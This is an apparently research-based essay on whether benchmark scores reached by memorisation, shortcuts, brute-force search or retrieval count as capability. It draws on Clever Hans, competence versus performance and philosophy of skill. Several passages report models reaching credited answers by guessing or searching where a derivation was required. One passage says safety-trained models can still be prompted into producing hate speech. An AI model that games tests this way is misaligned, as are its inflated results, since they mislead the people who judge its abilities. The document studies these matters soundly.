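# Should a benchmark score reached by memorisation, shortcuts or brute-force search count as the capability?

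## What does a benchmark score claim, and by what routes can it be reached?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Developers publish the scores, and readers usually take a high score as evidence that a system has some capability, such as reasoning or programming. But a system can get the right answers by working them out, recalling them from its training data, exploiting a quirk of the test, trying thousands of candidates, or finding the answers somewhere it can access during the test. Philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers disagree about which of these amount to having the capability. Psychologists faced the same problem before there were computers, when they studied a horse that appeared to do arithmetic.

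### Clever Hans

Clever Hans was a horse owned by a Mr von Osten, a former mathematics teacher who showed him daily in a Berlin courtyard and charged nothing. Hans answered questions by tapping his right forefoot. Asked for 2/5 plus 1/2, he tapped nine times and then ten, for 9/10. He also gave the factors of 28, told the time and spelled words in a number code, and he did much of this for strangers when his owner was away. In September 1904 thirteen men, including a circus manager and the director of the zoo, watched for tricks and found none.

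One of the thirteen, the psychologist Carl Stumpf, began a longer investigation that October, and his co-worker Oskar Pfungst ran the experiments. Pfungst's *Clever Hans* (1911, first published in German in 1907) describes the test that mattered most for arithmetic. Von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another. Neither man knew the other's number, so only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 right. When the men repeated the problems knowing the sums, he got 29 of 31. With numeral cards, he was right 8% of the time when nobody present could see the card and 98% when the questioner could. Pfungst then fitted Hans with large blinders and found that he was right 89% of the time when the questioner was in view but only 6% when the questioner was out of sight.

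So the horse needed to see a person who knew the answer, and Pfungst eventually found out why. People who asked Hans a question leaned forward very slightly to watch his hoof, and he began to tap. When the count reached the number they expected, they jerked their heads up very slightly, and he stopped. They were unaware of both movements. Once Pfungst knew the signal, he could produce it at will. He asked Hans for 3 plus 4 and kept still until the count reached 14, and Hans tapped 14.

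Before these experiments, some critics had proposed that Hans relied on "purely mechanical memory", which would have made him learned but not intelligent. Stumpf, in a supplement to the book, calculates how far memory could have taken him. Only 25 pairs of numbers have a sum of ten or less (45 if the order counts), and a patient teacher could drill every one. Beyond that, the combinations soon become too many to drill. Von Osten therefore thought that Hans proved he grasped what numbers were when he solved new problems. This was quite a good argument against memory, but it didn't rule out a process that was neither memory nor arithmetic.

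Melanie Mitchell applies the case to her own field in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on her keynote at a large AI conference in 2025. She complains that AI researchers seldom do what Pfungst did, which was to think of another strategy that would produce the same answers and then design a test to detect it.

### What a score is supposed to show

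People usually report a benchmark score as evidence of something broader than performance on the particular items. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand in for the attribute its designers want to measure. Psychologists call this attribute, as distinct from the score, the construct. In GSM8K, for example, the task is to answer word problems from grade-school mathematics, the metric is an exact match with the right answer, and the construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning.

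The word problems in GSM8K are a sample from a much larger set that its designers could have written. Someone who cites the score as a sign of reasoning is therefore claiming, beyond the count of right answers, that the system would do about as well on the problems left out and that doing well on such problems takes multi-step reasoning. Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for the degree to which evidence supports such an interpretation. Only 53.4% of the articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed offered any evidence of construct validity for their benchmark.

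"Capability" is the looser word, and the one used in announcements and policy documents. It means what a system can do. People disagree about how much more than success on the test this requires.

### Five routes to one answer

A route is the process by which a system arrives at its answer to an item. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea with a quadratic equation. A quadratic such as x² − 7x + 12 = 0, whose solutions are 3 and 4, can illustrate all the routes that matter here.

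The intended route is the process that the test's designers assumed a successful test-taker would use, which here is the quadratic formula or factoring. Ren and colleagues count a method as intended if experts in the subject would accept it as a legitimate exercise of the skill, even if it differs from the worked solution in the answer key.

A system takes the memorised route when it reproduces all or most of an answer that it stored during training. In this example, its training data included the equation with "3 and 4" next to it. The usual cause is contamination, which means that the training data contains test items, their answers or close variants. Even without an exact copy, a model can piece together an answer from similar questions in its training data. Mitchell calls this "approximate retrieval", a term she borrows from the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati.

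A shortcut is a rule that gives right answers on a test because of a regularity in the test, and fails where that regularity is absent. Suppose the solutions to every quadratic equation on a test are two consecutive whole numbers. Then a system can solve x² − 7x + 12 = 0 by ignoring the 12 and splitting the 7 into 3 and 4, and the same method will score 100% on the test. Given x² − 7x + 10 = 0, it will still answer 3 and 4, but the solutions are 2 and 5. Hans also took a shortcut, which worked because his questioners knew the answer.

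Brute-force search means generating and checking a large number of candidates with little knowledge of which are promising. A program could try every whole number from −1,000 to 1,000 and keep the ones that fit. It would solve this equation and the last one, but it would find no solution to x² − 7x + 11 = 0, whose solutions are not whole numbers.

The remaining route is answer retrieval, in which the system finds an existing solution during the test, for example on the web or in a file left there by mistake. This differs from memorisation, where the system has already stored the answer before the test begins.

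Current models use these routes often enough to affect their scores. Ren and colleagues collected 3,528 solutions by eleven models to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, and looked for right answers that the models had reached by guessing, recall, enumeration or numerical search where the problem called for a derivation. Depending on the model, between 8.2% and 44.1% of the answers that earned credit were reached in one of these ways. On easy textbook problems, the rate for all solutions, right or wrong, was 2.2%. A panel of models judged the solutions, and it agreed with human experts about three times in four. Because the panel missed 39% of the cases that experts confirmed, Ren and colleagues treat their figures as lower bounds. That seems too confident at the low end of the range, since the panel also flagged 17% of the solutions that experts had passed.

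### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists describe the gap between a score and what lies behind it by distinguishing competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, the behaviour observed on a given occasion. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) traces the distinction to the linguist Noam Chomsky in 1965 and gives the two standard examples. A student who cheats performs well without competence, while one who knows the material may panic and perform badly.

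The second kind of gap, where the test-taker has the capability but fails the test, is easy to overlook in machines. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) compares it to a child who understands that other people can hold mistaken beliefs but fails a test of that understanding because of how the question is worded. A language model can likewise fail because it cannot produce the required answer format, even though it assigns the right answer a higher probability than the alternatives.

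Both gaps can appear in the same models on the same puzzles. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested three models on ConceptARC, a benchmark of 480 puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The models were asked to give the rule as well as the finished grid. When the puzzles were presented as text, with a number for each colour, OpenAI's o3 got 77.1% of the grids right, slightly more than the human participants' 73.0%. But some of the rules behind the correct grids were odd. In one puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle of a row, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 found it by listing the rarest colour codes and picking the second smallest number, a method that would fail if the colours were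 renumbered. According to Mitchell's account of the experiment, the models stated the intended rule for about 70% of the grids they got right, compared with about 90% for people.

When the puzzles were given as images, o3's score at the same setting fell to 5.6%. But the models often stated the intended rule and then failed to apply it, for instance because they misjudged the size of the grid. A reader judging by accuracy alone would have overrated the models on text and underrated them on images. The stated rules are only indirect evidence of what a model did, but in over 90% of the cases Beger and colleagues checked, the rule matched the grid the model produced.

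Taking a shortcut also does not prove that a system had no other way to solve the problem. Ren and colleagues told models to derive their answers properly or admit that they could not. Across all their hard problems, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3% under the strictest instruction, and the models mostly gave up where they had previously guessed or searched. On competition mathematics, which the models found easier, one version of the instruction raised the share of correct, properly derived answers from 51.9% to 56.2%. This small rise suggests that the models had sometimes used a shortcut on problems they could solve without one.

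### Three systems that score 100%

Suppose a benchmark for addition consists of 100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers. There are 90 two-digit numbers, from 10 to 99, so there are 8,100 possible pairs. System A has stored only the sums for the 100 pairs in the benchmark. System B has stored the sums for all 8,100. System C has stored no sums of two-digit numbers; it adds the units, carries if necessary, and adds the tens.

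All three score 100%. If the testers draw a fresh 100 pairs at random, A will get about one right, because it covers only 1.2% of the domain. B and C will score 100% on any number of two-digit sums. Their answers differ only outside the domain. B cannot answer 412 + 359, while C can by working through one more column.

Hardly anyone would say that A can add, but B is a harder case. Millière and Rathkopf define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions, and B meets the standard for two-digit addition on every possible pair. They also write that a model relying on a giant lookup table of sums would not be competent at addition, because it could not cope with new cases. These statements can both be true if the construct is addition in general. If the construct is two-digit addition, B has no new cases to fail on, and a critic who still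 wants to exclude it must object to how it produces its answers.

C's ability to add can also be questioned. It will run out of memory on long enough numbers, but a person with a pencil would eventually give up too, so "can add" never meant success on every sum. Its method may also differ greatly from a schoolchild's, though Millière and Rathkopf argue that this shouldn't count against a system whose method is general. Whether B's complete record within its domain is enough depends on which philosophical account of ability one accepts.

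### Three questions that people run together

Disputes about benchmark scores often slide between three different questions, and an answer to one may settle nothing about the others.

A score's accuracy depends on how the answers are marked, regardless of how the model reached them. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* describes a benchmark whose answer key listed "$5" and whose grading program marked "5 dollars" and "$5.00" wrong. In another example, the model DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-to-last to second place after researchers corrected the benchmark.

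Solving a benchmark's problems by the intended route does not guarantee that the success will carry over to new cases. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics contest that forbids calculators, so its writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model could solve every problem as the writers intended and still go wrong when the numbers are large.

Even when a score is accurate and the success carries over to similar problems, the process can still be questioned. One problem in the study by Ren and colleagues was to find six consecutive prime numbers whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested the odd numbers near it for primality, and multiplied runs of six consecutive primes until one product matched. Ren and colleagues class this as a hack because a local search replaced the number theory the problem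 was meant to call for. But a whole number has only one prime factorisation, so the match proves the answer, and the same method would work on any similar product of that size. The only remaining objection is to the process, and it depends on what the problem was meant to test.

With Hans the marking was sound too, since he tapped the right number about nine times in ten when his questioner knew it. He failed on the other two counts, and the failure to carry over exposed the process. The second and third questions can have different answers, as the primes show, but they are easy to treat as one because the process is often discovered this way.

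### How a system got there, and what it does now

The route is what a system does when it is given an item, which is separate from how it came to work that way. Von Osten spent four years teaching arithmetic to the horse Hans with wooden pins and a counting frame, using a method that Stumpf thought might even suit human beginners. Hans learned to read head movements instead, which Pfungst calls an unintentional by-product of an unsuccessful attempt at real education.

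A programmer might have written System C's procedure, or C might have learned it from a million worked sums that happened to include all 100 test items. In the second case the benchmark is contaminated, but C still adds the columns each time and would do as well on sums outside its training data. A rule that disqualified every system trained on test items would therefore wrongly exclude C. It would also be a mistake to require only proper teaching in the subject, because Hans would then qualify.

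## Does having a capability require reaching the answer in a particular way?

### The simple view

The simplest answer is no, because a system that reliably does a task can do it, whatever goes on inside. People already talk this way about most things that aren't human. A pocket calculator can multiply, though not the way schoolchildren do. When a biologist says an enzyme can't digest a certain protein, or a meteorologist says warmer air can hold more moisture, they are talking about results.

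For many purposes, people also need to know only the results. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, give the example of an algorithm that detects a rare disease. A patient whose disease it catches has little reason to care how it works. The algorithm is useful if, in the population where doctors will use it, it finds the disease in people who have it and raises few false alarms about people who don't.

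Critics who demand more than results may be demanding something that no evidence could supply. *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?* (2025) defends using language models to find themes in material such as interviews, against the objection that machines cannot understand meaning. Drawing on Alan Turing's proposal to judge machines by their behaviour, the paper replies that these critics have confused the practical question of how to evaluate the output with a claim about what machines are. If no output could count against that claim, it doesn't help anyone interpret a score.

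Most people who report benchmark scores take the simple view without saying so. According to Jo and Wilson, nearly all AI evaluations follow classical test theory. Its equation is φ = θ + ε, where φ is the observed score, θ is the true score and ε is a random error that averages zero. The evaluator averages the marks for each item and treats the result as the capability. But a model's errors often depend on how a question is worded, so Jo and Wilson add a term, s(x), for the effect of the wording x. A benchmark usually has only one wording for each question, so s(x) stays the same however often the evaluator repeats the test. Repeating the test therefore can't reveal that a model has memorised a question in its published wording.

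A defender of the simple view can accept all of this. "Reliably" has to mean succeeding across the whole task, which rules out System A, the program that has stored only the 100 sums on its test. Stated more carefully, the view is that a model can do a task if, under some suitable conditions, it would succeed on nearly any instance of it.

### Kevin and the Ming vases

The philosophers Harding and Sharadin argue in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that even this version is too generous. They believe it is the version most AI researchers have in mind, and they test it on an imaginary man called Kevin, who looks at vases and says which are from China's Ming dynasty and which are forgeries.

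Kevin might get one vase right by luck, so an account of capability has to require reliability. Harding and Sharadin make the point with an imaginary model called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every word fragment at random. UNIFORM has a tiny chance of producing the right answer to any question, but nobody would say it can therefore answer every question.

Kevin might also get vases wrong because he is distracted or the light is poor. He hasn't lost his skill, so the account has to separate competence from performance. Similarly, the wording of the prompt and the procedure for choosing each next word can greatly change a language model's score while the model itself stays the same.

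The careful version of the simple view accounts for luck and bad lighting. Harding and Sharadin object that Kevin could be right about almost every vase, in good light and bad, and still be unable to detect forgeries. He may have seen all these vases before with their labels and remember which were which, in which case his success shows that he can recognise vases. Or he may be sorting them by wear, and in this collection the battered ones happen to be the forgeries. Harding and Sharadin call the missing requirement non-coincidence. A success doesn't support a claim of ability if the system was doing something else that happened to give the same answer.

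They think this happens often with real models. GPT-4, for example, had largely memorised a set of questions used to test causal reasoning, and BERT, an earlier model, did well on tests of logical inference partly by checking whether two sentences shared words.

The requirement also closes a loophole in the simple view. Because performance depends so much on the prompt, Harding and Sharadin want testers to look for the conditions that suit each model best, even if this means a different prompt for each one. But a tester who can choose any prompt can choose one that contains the answers, and almost any model would then succeed reliably under "some suitable conditions". A higher standard of reliability wouldn't rule that prompt out, so the simple view needs some other restriction.

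### Succeeding when it "tries"

Their solution adapts an idea about human ability, that a person can do something when they would do it if they tried. The idea goes back at least to the philosopher G. E. Moore in the early twentieth century. In the short version of their solution, a model has a capability when it "would reliably succeed" at the task if it "tried".

The quotation marks around "tried" are there because Harding and Sharadin don't assume that models have intentions. In their full definition, a model is able to do a task if there are some background conditions in which, across the task's instances, it reliably succeeds when its output is best explained as directed at doing the task.

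One proposed behavioural test checks whether an output is directed at the task. The output should change when the tester changes something in the input that matters to the task, and stay the same when the tester changes something that doesn't.

Suppose someone asks a model for 23 + 34 and it outputs 57. If it is adding, it should pass two tests. Its answer should change if the person replaces 23 with 24, and it should stay 57 if they ask for "the sum of 23 and 34" instead. If the prompt had begun with an instruction to output 57 whatever the question, the model would still give the right answer, but it would also output 57 for 24 + 34, so it would fail the first test. If the instruction had been to output a random number between 50 and 60, the model might again output 57, but a harmless rewording would probably change its answer, so it would fail the second test.

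Each case has a rival explanation, such as copying a number from the prompt, and the tester has to change the input so that addition and the rival explanation predict different outputs. For Kevin, the tester could use a vase he has never seen or a forgery in perfect condition.

The whole evaluation then has five steps:

1. Decide what will count as doing the task, and generate many instances of it.
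2. Choose several sets of background conditions, such as different prompts, and carry out the next two steps for each set.
3. Run every instance through the model.
4. Apply a test, fixed in advance, of whether each output was directed at the task, and throw away the outputs that fail it.
5. Conclude that the model has the ability if, under at least one set of conditions, it reliably succeeds on the instances that remain. If there is no such set, conclude that it lacks the ability.

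Suppose a tester gives a model 1,000 sums. With a plain prompt, it refuses 300 and gets 665 of the other 700 right. The usual accuracy score is 66.5%, but the model is right on 95% of the sums it attempts. With another prompt, it attempts 980 and gets 970 right, which is 99%. The tester concludes that the model can add and that the refusals reflect only its willingness to try. Harding and Sharadin explain the effect of safety training in the same way. A model trained to avoid hate speech tries to produce it much less often, but a clever prompt can still elicit it, so the model never lost the ability.

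The behavioural test has a weakness, though. Suppose System A returns a blank for every sum it hasn't stored. If 23 + 34 is stored and 24 + 34 isn't, changing 23 to 24 changes the output from 57 to a blank. The test requires only a different output, so System A passes. On sums it hasn't stored, most changes to the numbers leave the output blank, so the tester discards those outputs. Almost everything left is a stored sum, and System A gets all of those right, so a tester who followed the steps literally would conclude that it can add.

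Requiring the new answer to be correct would catch System A, but it would also exclude genuine attempts that fail, so a model that added badly would hardly ever count as trying. As a safeguard, Harding and Sharadin warn that a verdict is weaker when the model "tries" on only a narrow range of instances. System A would have tried on about 1% of them. The warning is enough here, but only if testers publish the number of outputs they discarded alongside the success rate.

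### When Kevin has seen every vase

Harding and Sharadin accept that someone can have a capability through memory or a rule of thumb. They add in a footnote that Kevin lacks the capability only if there is some possible case in which the coincidence no longer holds. If he has memorised every Ming vase there is, or if his rule of thumb gives the right answer for all vases, they think it is fair to say that he can detect forgeries, and that memory or the rule of thumb is how he does it.

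Their objection is therefore to memorising only some of the cases, not to memory itself. Memorising the vases in one collection is a poor way to detect forgeries because it doesn't help with vases outside that collection. By this standard, System B can add two-digit numbers because it has stored all 8,100 sums.

They also concede that an ability can be limited to certain settings. Philosophers distinguish a generic ability, which covers the ordinary range of cases, from a specific one, which covers a particular occasion or restricted setting. "Jian can hit a home run" is a generic claim, while "Jian can hit a home run on the next pitch" is specific. If an auctioneer handles only vases that Kevin has seen before, Kevin can do his job there without the generic ability to detect Ming forgeries. Likewise, a model that memorised its test questions has a specific ability in any setting where it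 never meets a new question.

A model can also have a generic ability without the specific one. Suppose a company runs a model behind a filter that blocks every harmful output. In that setting, neither the model nor the combined system can produce such outputs, but the model would as soon as someone removed the filter. Harding and Sharadin compare this to a person who can break vases but can't break one in thick bubble wrap without unwrapping it first.

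However, specific abilities are very easy to have, because any system has one in a setting that contains only the questions it gets right. System A can "add" wherever its 100 sums are the only ones that come up. When a developer announces that a model can program, readers take this as a generic claim, and a specific ability does little to support it. The auctioneer would also want to know Kevin's limits before accepting vases from a new seller.

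Harding and Sharadin admit that their test will sometimes fail to settle the matter:

- It looks only at behaviour, so it can't separate two capabilities that produce the same behaviour under all conditions. They think "genuine" understanding of language, as opposed to sensitivity to which words occur together, may be a case of this.
- For some tasks, such as translation, almost any change to the input is relevant, so the tester has no harmless change to try.
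- It is often unclear how much a tester has to reword a question before a memorised answer stops being useful, especially when the developer keeps the training data secret.

Several explanations may fit the same behaviour. To tell which is correct, a tester may have to look at the computation inside the model, which is possible for some models but difficult.

The definition has its own problem when training stops a model from ever trying. Imagine safety training so thorough that no prompt could get the model to attempt hate speech. Many people would say that the training had removed the ability. Yet it may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, and under the definition it would then still have the ability. The old analysis of human ability has the same problem, and Harding and Sharadin suggest a fix from that debate, which is to say that a model has an ability only if there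 is something it is actually in a position to do by which it would succeed.

### Success that comes from competence

A closely related problem in philosophy is whether a true belief reached by luck counts as knowledge. Most philosophers say it doesn't. Virtue epistemologists say this is because the success lacks the right connection to the person's own abilities. Ernest Sosa, one of the best known, explains his version of this view in *the virtue epistemologist*, an interview with Marshall.

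Sosa treats a judgement as an attempt to get something right, much as an archer's shot is an attempt to hit a target. He calls an attempt "apt" if its success manifests the person's relevant competence. An archer's full competence at a given moment depends on her skill, her shape (whether she is tired, for example) and her situation, such as the distance and light. Kevin's distraction is a matter of shape and the bad lighting is a matter of situation, so Sosa's account makes the same allowance for poor performance as Harding and Sharadin's.

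Sosa finds the idea in Aristotle, who observed that a person can produce something grammatical by chance or under someone else's supervision. To be proficient in grammar, the person has to produce it from their own knowledge. Clever Hans was a case of supervision, since the questioner did all the arithmetic.

John Greco defends a similar view in *Knowledge and success from ability* (2009), where he treats knowledge as a kind of success through ability. A review of his book *Achieving Knowledge* illustrates what he means by ability with the baseball player Derek Jeter. Jeter has a stable disposition to get hits in the right conditions, more often than most professionals, so when he hits a hard line drive, people credit his skill. An intellectual ability is likewise a stable disposition to form mostly true beliefs in a certain environment.

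Unlike a definition of ability, these accounts allow for the fact that a model may have an ability and still get a particular answer right some other way. Sosa's example is a quiz contestant who wants to answer correctly and knows he is only guessing. He might have worked the answer out with more time, but he wins the point by guessing. When models guess or search on problems they could have solved by derivation, the score is poor evidence of the ability even if they have it.

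Virtue epistemology is less helpful to anyone who wants to exclude memory altogether. Sosa counts memory as a competence, alongside perception and inference, so when Kevin recognises a vase from last year, his success is apt as recall. Whether it is also apt as forgery detection depends on which competence the task requires, and Sosa's definition leaves that to whoever describes the task. Greco's account is even more lenient. If an ability is just a stable disposition to succeed in an environment, Kevin has one at the auction house.

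Some philosophers also doubt that the competence has to be reliable. *Reliable Knowledge*, a reply to the philosopher John Turri, describes his view that a child's first step and a beginner's first chord are achievements, even though the child and the beginner fail most of the time. On this view, someone can deserve credit for a success before they can repeat it. This seems right about children, but it helps little in interpreting a benchmark score, which is supposed to predict what the system will do next. The reliability needed does vary with the task. One correct proof of a theorem is enough, and Harding and Sharadin note that a single success may be enough to worry about when the capability is harmful.

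### Mechanistic chauvinism

None of these philosophers says that a system must reach its answer the way a person would. Millière and Rathkopf think critics of language models often assume that it must, and they call this mistake "mechanistic chauvinism". When a model matches human performance, a mechanistic chauvinist infers that its strategy isn't general just because it differs from the human one. They sum up the view as "all cognitive kinds are *human* cognitive kinds".

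Some argue that competence should depend on how general and flexible a system's computations are. On this view, a network that added by a method no human has ever used could still be better at addition than any person.

They consider the objection that human thinking is the natural standard, because humans are the only undisputed example of thinking with language and language models learn from human text. They agree that research has to start with human abilities, which show researchers what to look for first, but they say a system doesn't have to match those abilities to qualify. They want the question to stay open to evidence. If the definition of a competence includes facts about how brains physically carry it out, no silicon computer can have it, whatever it does, and experiments become pointless.

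This argument is convincing against anyone who defines addition as something done by neurons, but it is less clear how many critics define it that way. Most of those who point to a model's odd methods also suspect, sometimes correctly, that the methods will fail on new cases.

A test of whether someone understands mistaken beliefs shows why the suspicion is reasonable. In the version that *Agentic Large Language Models* describes, a boy called Maxi has chocolate in a blue cupboard, and it ends up in a green one while he is away. A person who understands that Maxi is mistaken will say he looks in the blue cupboard. If the cupboard doors are transparent, however, Maxi can see where the chocolate is, so the answer should change to the green cupboard.

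*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) reviews the evidence from stories of this kind. In one study, GPT-3 did about as well as nine-year-old children. When another researcher made small changes to the stories, its performance fell sharply. In Harding and Sharadin's terms, the model was not sensitive enough to changes that mattered.

Millière and Buckner conclude that the validity of such a test depends on the algorithms and representations behind the answers as well as the answers themselves. This is consistent with rejecting chauvinism, which one of them helped name. A short test works for children because psychologists have independent reasons to think that a child who passes has a flexible understanding of other minds. They have no such background knowledge about a language model, which might pass by piecing together patterns from its training data.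 When a system's process is unfamiliar, it therefore makes sense to test it on more cases rather than ignore its results.

### How general is general enough?

If capability depends on generality, it comes in degrees, and the degree depends on which cases one includes. Numbers from 10 to 999 form 990 × 990 = 980,100 ordered pairs. System B has the answers to only 8,100 of them, or about 0.8%, which is a smaller share than the 1.2% of two-digit sums that System A covers. If A can't add two-digit numbers because it covers so few of the sums, then B can't add numbers from 10 to 999 for the same reason.

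In his interview with Marshall, Sosa says that a competence can vary in breadth as well as reliability. An archer who shoots only at targets a foot away will almost never miss, but that takes little skill. System B is similarly perfectly reliable but rather narrow. A single accuracy figure can't show how broad a competence is, because it measures reliability only over the range the test's designers chose.

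Real models also mix memorising with general computation. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) describes memorising and generalising as nearly always a matter of degree, in both models and natural language. *Reason to Rote* (2025) found that language models still ran their general computations on items whose wrong answers they had memorised. Millière and Rathkopf mention a small network that had already learned a general method for clock arithmetic while memorised answers still interfered with it. Such a network both memorises and computes, so it would be a mistake to ask which of the two it does.

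Generality cannot always mean having a rule, either. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a language model can learn the rule that turns "jump" into "jumped", but has to memorise that "go" becomes "went". The capital of France also has to be memorised. A system that applied the general rule to every verb would say "goed", so its more uniform method would be worse. Questions like these are meant to be answered from memory, and a benchmark that counts recalled answers is measuring the right thing.

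Suppose everyone agrees on the range of cases, and two systems succeed equally often on all of them. If the claim is only that each system *can* do the task, very little is left to disagree about. Harding and Sharadin's behavioural test can't separate the systems if their outputs always match. Millière and Rathkopf might still want to separate them, because they ask for generality in a system's *computations*, and imaginary lookup tables test whether that requirement is right. But someone who denies that one of the systems can do the task has to say what it can't do, and can't give any case as an example.

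People have more room to disagree when the construct being measured names a process. "Mental arithmetic" excludes using a calculator by definition, however good the answers are. "Mathematical reasoning" is harder, because some people mean solving mathematical problems and others mean deriving the solutions. They can agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether its score shows mathematical reasoning.

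Jo and Wilson describe cognitive diagnostic models, a family of statistical models in which the evaluator must list the skills each item calls for and state how they combine. To solve 3 + 4 − 1, for example, a test-taker needs both addition and subtraction. If an item can be solved in several ways, the evaluator can specify that any one of the listed skills is enough. A test-taker with the required skills answers correctly with probability 1 − s, where s is the chance of a slip. One without them answers correctly with probability g, the chance of a lucky guess or a shortcut.

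One model found six consecutive primes with a given product by searching near the product's sixth root. Suppose it solves 90% of such problems this way, and the evaluator expects a model with the required skill to solve 90% (s = 0.1) and a model without it to solve 20% (g = 0.2). If the evaluator counts either number theory or search as the required skill, the result is consistent with the model having at least one of them. If the evaluator cares about the route and counts only number theory, the same result would look like strong evidence of a skill the model didn't use. To avoid this, the evaluator would have to include problems that number theory can solve and a local search can't.

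## Is the way a skill was acquired part of what the skill is?

Many people care how a system learned as well as how it solves problems. A program that practised on ten million problems impresses them less than a student who worked through one textbook, even if the two now solve the same problems in the same way.

People who say that how a skill was acquired matters might be making either a constitutive claim or an evidential one. The constitutive claim is that the right kind of history is part of what a skill is, so a system without that history lacks the skill, however well it performs. The evidential claim is that history is only evidence of how the system will do on cases nobody has tried.

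Suppose a programmer writes one copy of System C, the column-adding program, and training happens to produce an identical one. If skills have to be learned, only the trained copy is skilled at addition. On the evidential claim, both are equally skilled, and anyone who has read the code can ignore where it came from.

### Habit and practice

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle contrasted drilled habit with trained intelligence. Fridland, in *Longer, Smaller, Faster Stronger*, quotes his example of a mountaineer crossing icy rocks in the dark in a high wind. The mountaineer is ready for emergencies, tries things out, and keeps any new trick that works. Ryle writes that each performance of a habit is "a replica of its predecessors", while each performance of an intelligent practice is "modified by its predecessors", because the person is still learning. Bäckström and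 Gustafsson stress that Ryle meant this as a difference in category, which suggests that more drill would never turn a habit into a skill.

Ryle, too, thought that having the right rule isn't enough. In an essay on knowing how, he argued against the doctrine that an action can be intelligent only if a separate act of theorising guides it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* explains, calculating and following instructions are themselves things people master by practice and sometimes get wrong.

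Most of what Ryle describes happens during the climb, though his contrast sounds like a claim about the past. Someone who didn't know how the man learned to climb could still see him test a foothold and change his mind.

Fridland ties skill more closely to how it was acquired. She argues that people learn skills by doing them, not by memorisation alone, and that practice has to include an intention to improve. For example, a gymnast may spend an afternoon practising where to put her hands on the beam without doing a back-handspring. But when Fridland explains what practice does, she points to its effects on the performer. A person who has practised a sequence of six movements may store it as two groups of three, which leaves two things to control instead of six. She argues that this grouping keeps even automatic movements under intelligent control. If so, anyone with the same groupings should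 have the same control, however they acquired them.

### Skills that have to be learned

In *Skill*, Pavese (2026) defines a skill as an ability to do something intentionally, which a person has acquired through learning and could improve. The Baroque painter Artemisia Gentileschi may have inherited a knack for painting, but she became skilled through years of training. Instincts don't qualify, because they develop in nearly every healthy member of a species regardless of its surroundings. For example, female mallards raised only among pintail ducks show no interest in pintail drakes, but start courting as soon as they see a male mallard.

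Habits are harder to exclude because people acquire them too. Pavese answers that repetition alone can form a habit, while a skill takes active learning and leaves the person in control. Some people with apraxia, a disorder that often follows a stroke, can't make the sign of the cross when asked, but make it without trouble on entering a church. Pavese thinks they have lost the skill but kept the habit.

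Learning from rewards can count as active learning on her account. This matters for AI because developers train many models this way. She describes an experiment in which people learned to press different buttons for two snacks. If one snack then lost its appeal, a person acting on a goal would press its button less, while a person acting from habit would keep pressing it as before.

A tester can check for this kind of control without knowing anyone's history. To isolate the role of history, imagine a girl who never learned to add but could do it from birth, with as much control as any accountant, including the ability to make mistakes on purpose. On Pavese's definition she has no skill at addition, though no examiner could find anything wrong with her work.

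That is less strange than it sounds, because Pavese treats skills as one kind of ability, and the girl would still have the ability. Pavese also says that she is tidying up a word which people ordinarily apply to talents and instincts as well. Her definition may well pick out something that biologists and psychologists need to study. It gives no reason to deny that the girl can add, or that a program can, and a claim about capability is a claim about what a system can do. (Pavese also restricts skills to agents, so a language model would have to qualify as one before its training came into it.)

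The evidential view has a drawback too. People admire Gentileschi partly because she worked for her abilities, and on this view that part of their admiration has nothing to do with how skilled she was.

### Swampman

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning destroying him beside a swamp and, by coincidence, turning a dead tree into an exact molecular copy of him. The copy, Swampman, has no past, but it walks to Davidson's house, greets his friends and starts writing philosophy. Davidson concluded that it couldn't recognise anyone, because it had never met anyone, and that its words meant nothing.

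Most people's first reaction is that Swampman has thoughts. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* (Lalor, 1998) describes how this intuition conflicts with theories on which a mental state's content depends on its function, and its function on its history. Lalor looks for a compromise in which Swampman's states come to have content, while content still depends on structures that persist for the right causal reasons.

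Davidson was writing about meaning, but the story can be adapted to skill. If the lightning copied an experienced carpenter and the copy built a staircase, it would measure, cut and correct its errors exactly as she would have.

Defenders of the constitutive claim must say that the copy has no skill in carpentry when it starts. They could borrow Lalor's compromise and say that it becomes skilled after building a few staircases, but then it would gain a skill without any change in its work.

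Defenders of the evidential claim can say that the copy is skilled from the first cut. They have to accept that the usual evidence doesn't help here, since the copy never served the apprenticeship it seems to remember and someone else earned its certificate. To find out whether it can build a staircase, a customer would have to watch it build one or learn that it is an exact copy of someone who can. This position seems much easier to accept, at least when the question is what the copy can do.

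Copying a trained model onto another computer creates a similar case. The copy was never trained, but nobody thinks the company must train it again before it can translate. Someone who holds that a skill's history is part of the skill could reply that the copy inherits the original's history, because that training made it what it is, while only coincidence connects Swampman to Davidson. This reply works for real models, but it means that the history makes no difference a user could observe.

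### How to buy skill

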